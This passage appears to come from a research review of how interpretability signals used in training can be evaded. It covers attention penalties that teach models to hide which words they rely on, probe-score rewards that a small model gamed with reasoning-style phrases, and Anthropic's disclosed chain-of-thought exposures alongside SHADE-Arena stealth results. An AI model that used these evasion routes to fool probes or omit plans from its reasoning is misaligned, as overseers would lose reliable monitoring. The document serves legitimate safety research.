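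Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, repeated all the tasks except the one using reference letters, which were private. In the occupation task, the BiLSTM's attention to gender words, averaged over five random starts, fell to 3.7 per cent at λ = 0.1, a smaller drop than in the original, and to 0.015 per cent at λ = 1. Accuracy again barely changed.

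Habacker and colleagues suggest that the models may have found substitutes for the forbidden words, such as first names. Substitutes alone cannot explain the retained accuracy, because the comparison models could use them too and still did worse.

### Where the information went

The BiLSTM can copy information from a forbidden word to a neighbouring word. In "Ms. X practices medicine", the vector at "practices" can record that the text began with "Ms.", and attention to "practices" looks harmless. To test this, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to zero in a trained gender model. The model still classified over 99 per cent of the biographies correctly.

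Ordinary training seems to do most of this copying already. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that the vectors at different positions of an LSTM are so alike that randomly shuffling the attention weights does not change the predictions. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found that putting all of such a model's attention on a single word gives, for most words, nearly the same prediction as the whole text. A penalty on forbidden words therefore only has to shift attention to another position that already holds the information. An honest developer's penalty would do the same on this kind of data.

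The embedding model cannot copy information between words. When Pruthi and colleagues set its attention on pronouns to zero, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, so the signal had still been coming through the small weight left after training. The pronouns' vectors had grown longer during training, which offset the small weight, because each word adds αᵢhᵢ to the sum. In the gender task, attention fell from 99.2 to 0.8 per cent, so a vector would have to grow about 124 times longer to contribute as much as before, though the classifier may need less than that to classify correctly. This probably explains why attention levelled off at around 1 per cent in the embedding model in the two biography tasks, but fell much further in the BiLSTM.

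Weights and vector lengths also diverge in models that nobody trained to mislead. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found that in a standard BERT, the marker that separates passages received very large weights but had short vectors, so it contributed little. They recommend measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. That measure should expose the embedding model's lengthened vectors, but it would not help with the BiLSTM, whose vectors at the pronouns are no longer needed.

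In BERT, Pruthi and colleagues prevented forbidden and permitted words from attending to each other in any layer, to stop information being copied between them. Only the classification token, which BERT uses for its prediction, could attend to both groups. Accuracy on the gender task stayed at 99.9 per cent, even with less than 0.001 per cent of attention on the pronouns. Longer vectors seem unlikely to explain this, since they would have to be tens of thousands of times longer to offset such a small weight.

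Habacker and colleagues learned by email that the penalty covered only the last of the twelve layers, which suggests a simpler explanation. The classification token could attend to the pronouns in the first eleven layers without penalty and carry that information to the last layer. Neither group tested this, but if it is right, the attention weights in the earlier layers would show the model's reliance on the pronouns.

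Different random starts also led to different workarounds. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to transform one sequence into another, for example by swapping each pair of neighbouring symbols, and forbade attention to the symbol the model had to output next. Some models attended one or two positions away from the forbidden symbol, while others put all their attention on the first position. At λ = 0.1, forbidden attention in the swapping task averaged 24.4 per cent over five runs, with a standard deviation of 22.6, while accuracy was close to 100 per cent in every run. An auditor who learned to recognize one workaround could therefore miss another in a model trained with the same code and data.

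### How architecture sets the price of concealment

On the sentiment task, the embedding model could not easily work around the penalty. At λ = 1, its accuracy fell from 70.7 to 48.4 per cent, about the level it reaches without the review. The penalty had stopped the model from using the forbidden words, so it could no longer do the task. The attention weights even overstated its reliance on those words, which still received 8.7 per cent of attention but no longer helped. The BiLSTM lost part of its accuracy, and BERT lost almost none.

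Pruthi and colleagues suspected that the two smaller models had too few parameters. Habacker and colleagues tested this by enlarging the word vectors from 128 to 256 and 512. At λ = 1, the embedding model still scored between 51 and 52 per cent, and the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 64.9 to 57.3 per cent. Habacker and colleagues proposed instead that none of the permitted words in the task are useful. But the gender task also has few useful permitted words, and the embedding model scored 99.2 per cent on it.

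The number of different forbidden words may matter more. A few pronouns occur in thousands of biographies, so training can lengthen their vectors easily. A film review can express approval in hundreds of ways, and the embedding model would have to lengthen each word's vector separately, often from only a few examples. The BiLSTM and BERT can instead move information using a rule that works for any word. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

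The performance lost through concealment therefore depends on how many routes the penalty leaves open for information from the forbidden words, and adding parameters does not necessarily add a route. The loss also depends on the task. In English-to-German translation, setting λ = 1 reduced attention to the matching source words from 20.6 to 1.1 per cent, but the translation score fell from 24.4 to 20.6.

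Developers may be able to make attention harder to manipulate by changing the model. Mohankumar and colleagues altered the LSTM and trained it to keep the vectors at different positions distinct, after which the attention weights better indicated which words mattered. Tutek and Šnajder tied each position's vector more closely to its own word, which made predictions much more sensitive to changes in attention. Neither group penalized attention to forbidden words during training, so it is unclear how well these models would withstand such a penalty.

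Another option is to leave attention out of the training loss and change it after training. Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, trained a model that applied attention directly to word vectors, using biographies of nurses and dentists. They then reduced the attention on gender words at test time. The gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identified nurses fell from 0.19 to 0.03, while accuracy fell only from 95.8 to 95.1 per cent. Training could not lengthen the vectors in response, because the change came after it. The model also had no interaction between words, so information from the gender words was not copied into other words' vectors. The same intervention had almost no effect on the BiLSTM of Pruthi and colleagues.

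### Three readers of the highlighted words

Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether the altered attention weights mislead people. They showed three graduate students, who did not know about the research, predictions from BiLSTM occupation models with the attended words highlighted. Each student judged 50 examples from each of three models, all about 96 per cent accurate. The first was an ordinary model, the second was penalized for attending to gender words, and the third used a method from Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), which trains a model to give similar predictions to the original with attention as different as possible.

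| Model | Predictions that students thought gender influenced | Trust in the highlighting, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's method | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalty on gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

The students agreed almost perfectly on the individual predictions. The trust scores are much weaker evidence because each is an average of three whole numbers, so scores of 3.00 and 2.67 differ by only one point in total. Habacker and colleagues did not repeat the study because they considered the sample too small to be useful.

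The students had no information about the models except the highlighting, which the instructions described as marking the words thought to be responsible, so they predictably saw no influence of gender when no gender words were highlighted. Of the two manipulated models, the one trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method usually put all its attention on one uninformative word, which the students distrusted, while the one trained with the penalty on gender words still attended to plausible words such as "medicine". The loss that an honest developer would be more likely to write therefore produced the more convincing of the two misleading explanations.

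### Choices outside the loss

The attack required little skill in tuning. Habacker and colleagues learned that Pruthi and colleagues had used conventional settings without searching for better ones, whereas Heo and colleagues had adjusted λ for each of their saliency-map attacks. The attack also did not require an already trained network. Pruthi and colleagues applied the penalty to the embedding model and the BiLSTM from the beginning of training, so training from scratch does not by itself protect an honest developer.

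The researchers' intent had more effect on the data. Over 80 per cent of the surgeons in the original biographies were men, and Pruthi and colleagues made gender even more informative by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians. They designed the gender and sentiment tasks so that the forbidden words carried nearly all the useful information. In Zhong and colleagues' task, by contrast, words such as "on" carry little information about aggression, and the penalty did reduce the model's reliance on them.

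Pruthi and colleagues also chose which version of each model to report. They trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) and saved a checkpoint after each one. From the checkpoints within 2 per cent of the original accuracy on held-out data, they kept the one with the least attention on forbidden words.

This rule favours concealment. In all twelve rows of the classification table, the model trained without the forbidden words scored more than 2 points below the original. A checkpoint that had actually stopped using those words would probably have been just as inaccurate, so the rule would have rejected it. The embedding model's result on sentiment is far outside the margin, presumably because no checkpoint qualified. Pruthi and colleagues did not report the rejected checkpoints, so how the rule affected the other results is unknown.

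A well-meaning developer could easily adopt the same rule, since it picks the model with the cleanest explanation as long as accuracy drops only a little. For the rule to allow a model that doesn't rely on the forbidden words, the margin has to be at least as large as the accuracy those words contribute. The developer can estimate that contribution by training one more model with the words removed.

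## Probe scores used as a reward: reinforcement learning without a gradient through the probe

The penalties on saliency maps, input gradients and attention all gave the optimizer a gradient through the explanation. Reinforcement learning can use an explanation to train a language model without that gradient. The model writes several answers, a probe scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability work, reported in 2026 that it had reduced a model's false statements this way and that the probe still worked afterwards. In a student project at Stanford the same year, a model rewarded by a probe soon got nearly perfect scores for wrong answers.

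### Two updates from the same score

Suppose a probe estimates from a language model's activations how likely the model's answer is to be false. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model writes answer y to prompt x, let h be its activations on that text, and let p(h) be the probe's score. If the developer adds λ · p(h) to the loss, the gradient gains this term:

λ · (∂p/∂h) · (∂h/∂θ)

The first fraction is how fast the score changes with the activations, and the second is how fast the activations change with the weights θ. Because the text y stays fixed, the term changes the activations for this text even if the model remains just as likely to write it.

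In reinforcement learning, the developer instead turns the score into a reward, such as r = 1 − p(h), and applies a policy gradient:

change in θ = η · A · ∇ log π(y|x)

Here η is the step size, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes answer y more likely. The probe influences the update only through the advantage A, a single number that compares the answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. If four answers earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and the algorithm compares each with the average of the other three, the advantages are 0.53, 0, −0.13 and −0.40. The update then makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely.

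Differentiating the expected reward in full shows what the policy gradient leaves out:

∇E[r] = E[r · ∇ log π(y|x)] + E[∇r]

The first term changes which answers the model writes, and the second changes the reward for an answer it has already written. Standard policy gradients omit the second term because rewards usually come from outside the model, for example from a unit test, and do not depend on the weights once the answer is fixed. When the reward comes from a probe on the model in training, it does depend on the weights, because new weights produce new activations and so a new score for the same text. The second term is then the gradient through the probe, but the algorithm still omits it.

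### The rotation argument

A network can avoid a penalty on one direction in its activations by storing the same information along another direction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates this worry with the concept "cat".

A rotation is the simplest way to do this. Suppose a layer represents a false statement as the pair of activations (2, 0), and the probe's score is the first number. Rotating all the layer's activations by 90 degrees turns the pair into (0, 2). If the weights of the later layers are rotated to match, those layers compute exactly what they did before, so every possible answer keeps its probability, but the probe's score drops from 2 to 0. A new probe could still find the information in the second number.

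Differentiating through the probe pushes a network towards such a rotation, but a policy gradient does not. If we turn the first network gradually into the second without changing its outputs on the way, log π(y|x) stays constant along the whole path for every answer, so its slope in the direction of the path is zero. The policy gradient consists entirely of slopes of log π, each multiplied by an advantage, so it has no component along the path, whatever advantages the probe produces.

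A network with two weights, a and b, illustrates the difference. Its activation is h = a · x and its output is b · h. It starts with x = a = b = 1. Changing the weights to a = 0.5 and b = 2 would halve the activation and leave the output the same. A penalty on h lowers a, and the task loss then raises b to restore the output, so together they shrink the activation while preserving the output. The policy gradient depends on the two weights only through their product. At the starting point it changes both by the same amount, which changes the output.

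The argument does not guarantee that the probe will stay accurate. In the same example, if training makes an answer less likely by lowering both weights to 0.9, the activation also falls to 0.9. Changes in behaviour come with changes in activations, which may happen to mislead the probe. The proof also covers only very small steps of plain gradient descent. An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the update for each weight separately, can drift slightly along the path.

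A language model can also influence the probe's score without any rotation. Each word it writes becomes part of its input, so its activations at the end of an answer depend on how it phrased the beginning. If some phrasings lower the probe's estimate of falsehood without making the answer truer, the policy gradient will make them more likely.

This account fits the earlier results of Libon and colleagues with a fixed probe. It also fits those of *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, where the probe held up better under preference-based training than under a direct penalty.

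### Live probes and frozen copies

A live probe reads the activations of the model being trained. Alternatively, one can run the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and apply the probe to the copy's activations. Because the copy never changes, the reward depends only on the text. The omitted term E[∇r] is then exactly zero, and rotating the trained model's activations without changing its text cannot alter the reward.

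Accidental changes to a model's activations can affect training when the probe is live. Suppose training on another task shifts the activations so that the probe misses half of the model's false answers. The missed answers then receive high rewards, so the policy gradient makes them more common, even though the shift was accidental.

The frozen copy prevents this, but it requires the developer to run a second model. The probe also now measures how the original model represents the text, rather than how the trained model does. If the trained model has since acquired a reason to mislead its reader, and this is not evident from the text, it may not be detectable in the copy's activations either.

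A frozen copy of the model with a probe is close to an ordinary reward model, a network that scores outputs during training. A commenter on the essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* points out that many reward models are already language models with a linear layer on their final activations, which amounts to a probe. The commenter takes this as a sign that rewarding a probe's score need not do much harm to interpretability. The similarity also means that training finds outputs the probe overrates, a familiar weakness of reward models.

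### Goodfire's experiment with false statements

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), all at Goodfire, used a frozen copy to train Google's open language model Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false statements. The results reported here are Goodfire's own.

The prompts came from a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Checking such answers takes a lot of work because someone has to look up every claim. Prasad and colleagues did this once, on a sample, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, to label claims as supported or false and to judge attempted corrections. They then trained four probes on Gemma's activations to predict the labels.

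The first probe finds factual claims in an answer, and the second estimates whether each one is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma receives a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. The third and fourth probes score the retractions and corrections. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, whereas Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

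The reward multiplied the probe's score by two other scores, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. The original Gemma assigned both by reading the text. A gibberish correction would therefore earn little even if the probe overrated it. Another constraint kept the ratio of corrections to retractions at 60 to 40, because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it. Training lasted 360 steps.

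The main result is a 58 per cent reduction in false claims, but only part of it comes from training. If the original model made 100 false claims, the trained model on its own would make about 90. Inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma writes it prevents another 35, because it makes later claims more cautious and stops errors from building on each other. The corrections and retractions remove a net 13. The 58 per cent also depends on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The untrained Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, reduced false claims by roughly 31 per cent.

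Several checks suggest that the model did not simply exploit the reward. Gemini rated the corrections and retractions more highly as training went on, and most of the gain came by step 300. The model made 63.4 factual claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so it had not reduced its errors by claiming less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9 per cent of the time. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by two.

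These checks rely heavily on Gemini, which had also labelled the probes' training data with the same prompts and tools. If Gemini consistently misses some kind of error, the probes may have learned to miss it too, and the evaluation would count the error as a success. Prasad and colleagues audited a sample by hand to reduce this risk.

### What still worked afterwards

Prasad and colleagues thought the two reward probes might fail on the trained model's activations. To test this, they used the probes to choose among 32 attempts at each correction, first with activations from the frozen copy and then with activations from the trained model. Gemini judged the chosen attempts successful about equally often in both cases.

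The comparison used one random seed and tested only how the probes rank attempts. If every score had risen by the same amount, the probes would have made the same choices, but a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would have become less sensitive. More importantly, the trained model's activations never affected its reward. The result shows that 360 steps of training on text caused little accidental damage to these probes, but not that a probe keeps working when the reward depends on the activations it will later monitor.

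The probe that detects false claims was under even less pressure. Prasad and colleagues note that they never trained for or against its score, since the reward depended only on what Gemma did after the probe flagged a claim. On the trained model's answers with inserted corrections, 85 per cent of the flagged claims were false, and the probe flagged 56 per cent of all false claims. Before training, it had an AUC of 0.94 on validation data. These figures cannot show whether detection got worse, because AUC measures something different from the two percentages and the earlier test used claims that Gemini had marked out.

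Goodfire's summary of the research, *Features as Rewards*, concludes that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing its representations. The experiment did not really compare the two, because the probes read a frozen copy, so changing its own representations would not have raised the model's reward. The model could raise its reward only by writing better corrections or text that the frozen probes overrated, and the evidence suggests that it mostly wrote better corrections.

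Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay on the research programme behind the experiment, reports that the method held up over billions of tokens of training. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath said that when his team trained for longer, the model became incoherent before they saw the probe's signal fail, so they stopped. This limited how hard they could test the probe. The research paper acknowledges that more optimization might lead to evasion.

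McGrath said developers should not yet apply the method to frontier models, because it might spoil the tools auditors rely on. His colleague Dan Balsam advised against using it to make a model less deceptive. He preferred applying it to problems like false statements, where researchers can measure the outcome and little is at stake.

### A student project in which the reward failed

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) describe a project for a Stanford reinforcement learning course in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about a twentieth as many weights as Gemma-3-12B, on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. Each problem gives three or four numbers and a target, and the model has to combine all the numbers into an expression that equals the target. A short program can check the answer exactly.

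After ordinary training with this program as the reward, a linear probe could predict from the activations at the end of the model's reasoning whether the answer would be correct, with an AUC of 0.98. The probe's score was also useful as long as the model was not trained on it. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 per cent.

The students then made the probe's score the only reward. They ran the probe on a reference copy of the model, which they reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round. This copy therefore lagged only slightly behind the model being trained, which makes the set-up closer to a live probe than to Goodfire's permanently frozen copy. One run began with the model that had already learned the task, and the other with an earlier version that had only imitated example solutions. The table shows the average scores from the probe and the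 checking program.

| Step | Trained start: probe | Trained start: checker | Earlier start: probe | Earlier start: checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

In the first run, the checker's score fell by 25 points while the probe's score rose to almost 1. The checker gives 0.1 for a readable but wrong equation, so its average probably overstates accuracy. On new problems, the share of correct first answers fell from 55.0 to 23.6 per cent in the first run and from 29.0 to 7.3 per cent in the second. A developer watching the first run would have had little reason for concern during the first 30 steps or so.

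The model had learned to write neatly structured reasoning with phrases such as "step by step" and "this works", which tended to precede correct answers in the probe's training data. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven markers of this style. Before training on the probe, 15 per cent of the texts contained at least three of them. After the second run, all of the texts did, and the number of markers was no longer noticeably related to whether the answer was right. In one typical text, the model announced a step-by-step analysis and then gave an equation that used the same number twice.

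The policy gradient permits this kind of failure. Training made certain texts more likely, and those texts produced activations that the probe scored too high. Some of the rise in score could also have come from changes in the activations themselves, because the reference copy was repeatedly replaced. Scoring the final texts with the starting model would separate the two causes.

Yeung and Ramaswamy do report a change inside the model. Before training on the probe's scores, adding the probe's direction to the activations affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction. Afterwards, at one of the three strengths tested, accuracy was 8 points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one. They conclude that training partly turned the direction into a cause of the model's behaviour. But the test covered only about 100 partial answers, and at the highest strength accuracy was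 higher with the random direction, so chance could easily explain the 8-point difference.

They attribute the collapse to the model's "gradient access" to the probe. The model had no such access in the stricter sense of a gradient through the explanation, because the probe's score was used as a reward, as in Goodfire's experiment. Their results show that a reward can fail badly without that gradient.

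### Why the two experiments ended differently

Training time alone cannot explain the difference, because the student model failed within 100 steps while Gemma's corrections were still improving at step 360. The probe's simplicity does not explain it either. Prasad and colleagues argue that probes are harder to exploit than large reward models because they can express fewer patterns, but the students' linear probe was even simpler.

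The permanently frozen copy may have helped Goodfire, though it would not have stopped a model from copying a style. The probes' training data seem at least as important. Goodfire trained its reward probes on successful and failed attempts at the exact behaviour it wanted to reward. The students trained theirs on texts in which style and correctness went together, much as the grey square went with the digit in Decoy MNIST. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggested training a probe on solutions rewritten in a neutral style, but did not test this.

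The tasks also differed in how easily the model could earn the reward honestly. A model that does not know a date can retract its claim, and Goodfire's probes rewarded this. Countdown has no such option, and a small model that cannot find the equation can still write "step by step".

The students ran two other experiments that show the value of an independent check. In one, they multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, and the collapse did not occur. Accuracy on first answers was 61.1 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for training on the checker alone, but the difference was not statistically significant under their more cautious analysis. In the other, they used the probe only to select which four of eight answers would count in each update, and the checker supplied the reward. Accuracy again held up, and the model learned to give one answer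 instead of several. Both methods need a checker, but developers have most reason to use a probe on tasks that lack one.

### The dispute over probes in the reward

Defenders of probe rewards argue that the update changes the model's behaviour and leaves its representations mostly intact. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* adds that the probe has to be very robust if the model can do well at its task only by defeating it. If behaving as intended also works, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behaviour is to learn, because training would then reach the intended behaviour first.

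Critics answer that leaving out the gradient slows evasion but does not prevent it. Each time the model happens to write a bad answer that still scores well, training makes that answer more likely. Reinforcement learning is designed to improve behaviour without a gradient of the reward, and there is no obvious reason why it should find clever solutions to mathematical problems but not clever ways past a probe. These critics attribute the encouraging results to short training runs. Studies designed to test whether models can learn to evade probes have found that they sometimes can, even without a gradient through the probe.

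An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model's outputs. If training runs to its optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

(original probability) × exp(r/β)

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers are honest, 79 per cent are false and caught by the probe, and 1 per cent are false and missed. Honest answers and missed falsehoods earn a reward of 1, caught falsehoods earn 0, and β is 0.1. After training, about 95 per cent of answers are honest and 5 per cent are missed falsehoods. False answers have fallen from 80 to 5 per cent, which supports the defenders, but falsehoods that the probe cannot detect are almost five times as common as before.

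Suppose missed falsehoods receive a reward of 1.3, perhaps because another part of the reward favours confident answers. They then become as common as honest answers. At 1.5, they make up 88 per cent of the total. The outcome therefore depends less on whether undetected falsehoods exist than on whether they are rewarded more than honest answers. A weak penalty magnifies small differences in reward. With β at 0.001, the value Yeung and Ramaswamy used, the formula implies that a reward advantage of just 0.01 changes the ratio between two kinds of answer 22,000-fold. A short training run stops far from the formula's optimum, which is one reason its results are hard to extrapolate.

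The two sides also disagree about what happens to other probes. Differentiating through one probe may spoil only that probe, as in the rotation example, where a new probe would work again. One commenter on the essay guesses that a reward is worse for other probes, because it could teach a model to think in ways that trigger no probe at all. No experiment described here tests that guess, but the students' result makes it somewhat plausible, since text that imitates careful reasoning might also mislead human readers and other probes trained on the same data.

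Retraining the probe during training is also contentious. It would probably make the training more effective, but the essay raises the concern that it would teach a model to represent information in ways that no simple probe can read. When Libon and colleagues kept updating their harmfulness probe during training, a fresh probe still worked afterwards. However, their method passed gradients through the probe, and they studied only one kind of behaviour.

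Goodfire's essay proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing. This protects the test only if the two sets do not fail on the same cases. A second probe on another layer may give wrong scores to the same style of text as the first, but checking claims by web search would probably avoid that error. Critics in the discussion of *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* regard such an independent check as the main issue. One of them expects companies to adopt any technique that appears to work unless someone has already shown that it makes the remaining checks unreliable, and thinks the burden of proof should instead fall on those who want to use the technique.

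## Reasoning text exposed to the reward by mistake: Anthropic's incidents of 2025 and 2026

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use other models to read it and flag plans that would not show in the answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

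Developers who want to rely on a model's reasoning often try to keep it out of the reward computation. Anthropic has disclosed that it failed to do this for several of its Claude models. Two of the failures were technical errors that leaked the reasoning, while an earlier one was closer to an unclear policy.

### How a reward reaches the reasoning

Someone has to compute an attribution or a probe score from a model, whereas the model itself writes the chain of thought as part of its output. In reinforcement learning, the model samples some reasoning z and then an answer a, and a policy gradient treats the two as one text:

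change in θ = η · A · [∇ log π(z|x) + ∇ log π(a|x, z)]

The same advantage A multiplies both terms, so every update makes the reasoning more or less likely along with the answer. Two chains of thought that lead to the same answer earn the same reward if the reward depends only on the answer, but a grader that is also given the reasoning can score them differently.

In these incidents the explanation is the reasoning text itself, so the policy gradient acts on it directly, whereas it does not directly target the activations that a probe reads. Even a grader's yes-or-no verdict is enough to put this pressure on the text. OpenAI reports that when researchers have penalized reasoning text on purpose, models have sometimes learned to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave.

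### Claude Opus 4 and an unclear policy

In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) disclosed that training had put some pressure on the reasoning of that model and of Claude Sonnet 3.7. The pressure probably discouraged both models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning, and it may have made the reasoning less faithful in other ways. Anthropic gave further details to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but did not publish them.

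Of Anthropic's three cases, this one seems closest to an actual penalty on the reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions that the training of unnamed earlier models had components that could in principle have directly penalized unwanted content in the reasoning. Anthropic had no strict policy against such pressure in 2025, but moved away from it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. A critical post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought), attributes the case to unclear priorities within the company.

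METR had asked about this pressure while reviewing the pilot report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mostly agreed, but objected that a model could have a misaligned goal without writing about it, especially if training had discouraged such writing. METR still considered the risk of catastrophic sabotage very low.

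Anthropic later said the exercise had supported changes to training meant to make reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. In December 2025, it added a note to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought.

### Two errors in 2026

The Opus 4.6 system card, from February 2026, reports the first technical error. The reward took the reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01 per cent of training episodes (attempts at a task). In all the affected episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. A disproportionate share of these episodes occurred in the later parts of training.

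In a hypothetical run of a million episodes, that would be fewer than 100. But a grader judging whether such a report is harmful would probably react to reasoning about harm, so the pressure within each episode could have been strong. Redwood Research considers it plausible that even this error affected behaviour, because it came near the end.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* disclosed a much larger error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Reward code had access to the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes covered computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which are trained to predict which response a person would prefer.

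The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic doesn't give the share of episodes for either. The February system card had mentioned only the much smaller error, so it understated how often Opus 4.6's reasoning was exposed to the reward. A reader commenting under a forum copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that the error also affected two later models, in 7.8 per cent of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8.

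Anthropic does not know whether the exposure significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. It considers it plausible that the exposure had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing the reasoning down.

### When exposure becomes pressure

Another commenter on the same forum post argued that Anthropic had not really trained against the reasoning. They said the reward in computer-use, office and science tasks depends on whether the model completed the task, so its reasoning should not affect the reward.

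The argument is correct when the reward function receives the reasoning but does not use it. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a spreadsheet task and produces the same correct file each time. In two attempts, the reasoning mentions that copying the totals from a hidden answer sheet would be easier. A program that only compares the file with the correct one gives every attempt a reward of 1, so all the advantages are zero and the weights do not change.

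Now suppose a preference model reads the whole text and gives 0.8 to the two attempts without the remark and 0.6 to the two with it. If the algorithm compares each attempt with the average of the other three, the advantages are +0.13 and −0.13, so training makes the remark less likely even though the four files are identical.

The effect also depends on what the grader rewards or penalizes. A badly written checker that searched the entire text for the right number would reward a model for listing many candidate numbers in its reasoning. The reasoning would become harder to read, but the model wouldn't learn to hide anything. If the model sometimes copies from the answer sheet and a grader penalizes it for admitting this, it can earn more reward either by not copying or by copying without mentioning it, as with the bank's penalty on race.

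Other readers replied that the reward probably did depend on the reasoning, because developers often use a preference model to check responses against general rules of conduct, and such a model would naturally mark down a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's account partly supports them. The company confirms that preference models were given the reasoning in some cases and accepts that this would have applied some supervision to it. But the 8 per cent measures how often the reasoning was exposed, and the share of episodes in which it changed the reward could be much smaller.

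### Comparing exposed and unexposed models

Comparing Claude models with different amounts of exposure might show the effect. Anthropic regularly uses a test called SHADE-Arena, in which a model must complete a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without a monitoring model noticing. In the results below, the models reasoned before acting, and the monitor read their reasoning.

| Model | Reported pressure or exposure | Result in SHADE-Arena |
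|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | some pressure, amount unpublished | could avoid mentioning the side task |
| Opus 4 | some pressure, amount unpublished | could not avoid mentioning it |
| Opus 4.5 | none | mentioned it in 74% of cases |
| Opus 4.6 | both technical errors | mentioned it in 26% of cases |
| Mythos Preview | about 8% of episodes | about 3.8% undetected successes with long reasoning, up from about 0% for earlier models |

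The last three rows look like an effect of exposure. Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task much less often than its predecessor, and Mythos Preview was somewhat better still at keeping clues out of long reasoning. The first two rows do not fit this pattern, because two models that both trained under some pressure behaved in opposite ways.

Other tests show no clear pattern either. On a second side-task test, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Opus, depending on the setting. When testers told models to keep a password secret through a long conversation, Opus 4.6 did best, while Mythos Preview was no better than Opus 4.5. According to the forum comment about Opus 4.8, that model had far less exposure, but its stealth in SHADE-Arena did not differ significantly from that of Opus 4.7.

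Each of these models also differed from its predecessor in capability, training data and much else. More capable models might be better at following the instruction to be discreet. To isolate the effect of exposure, Anthropic would need to compare the affected model with one trained in the same way but without exposing its reasoning to the reward, and it has not reported training one.

The Opus 4.6 system card shows how easy it is to settle on a cause without that comparison. It suggests that the drop from 74 to 26 per cent may come from training on older models' reasoning and from Opus 4.6 occasionally writing reasoning-like text in its answers. Both are plausible, but the card does not mention another possible explanation, the larger error that Anthropic disclosed two months later.

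Anthropic did run a controlled experiment on a narrower question, whether Opus 4.6 hides a code in its reasoning, for instance in its choice of words or punctuation. Researchers trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning from 11,000 transcripts of Opus 4.6 solving mathematics problems, and another copy on paraphrases that would have erased most such codes. The two copies did about equally well on competition mathematics, and Anthropic reports a similar result for Mythos Preview.

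This is good evidence against a hidden code on mathematics problems. It doesn't address omission, which a grader's disapproval would be more likely to teach, because paraphrasing cannot restore something the model never wrote. Anthropic argues that when a model leaves a topic out of its written reasoning, that reasoning does little to help it think about the topic, so any such thinking has to fit into the network's computation for a single word. That would limit complicated hidden plans, but it doesn't answer METR's objection, because a simple goal may not need any written reasoning.

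### OpenAI's attempt to measure the pressure

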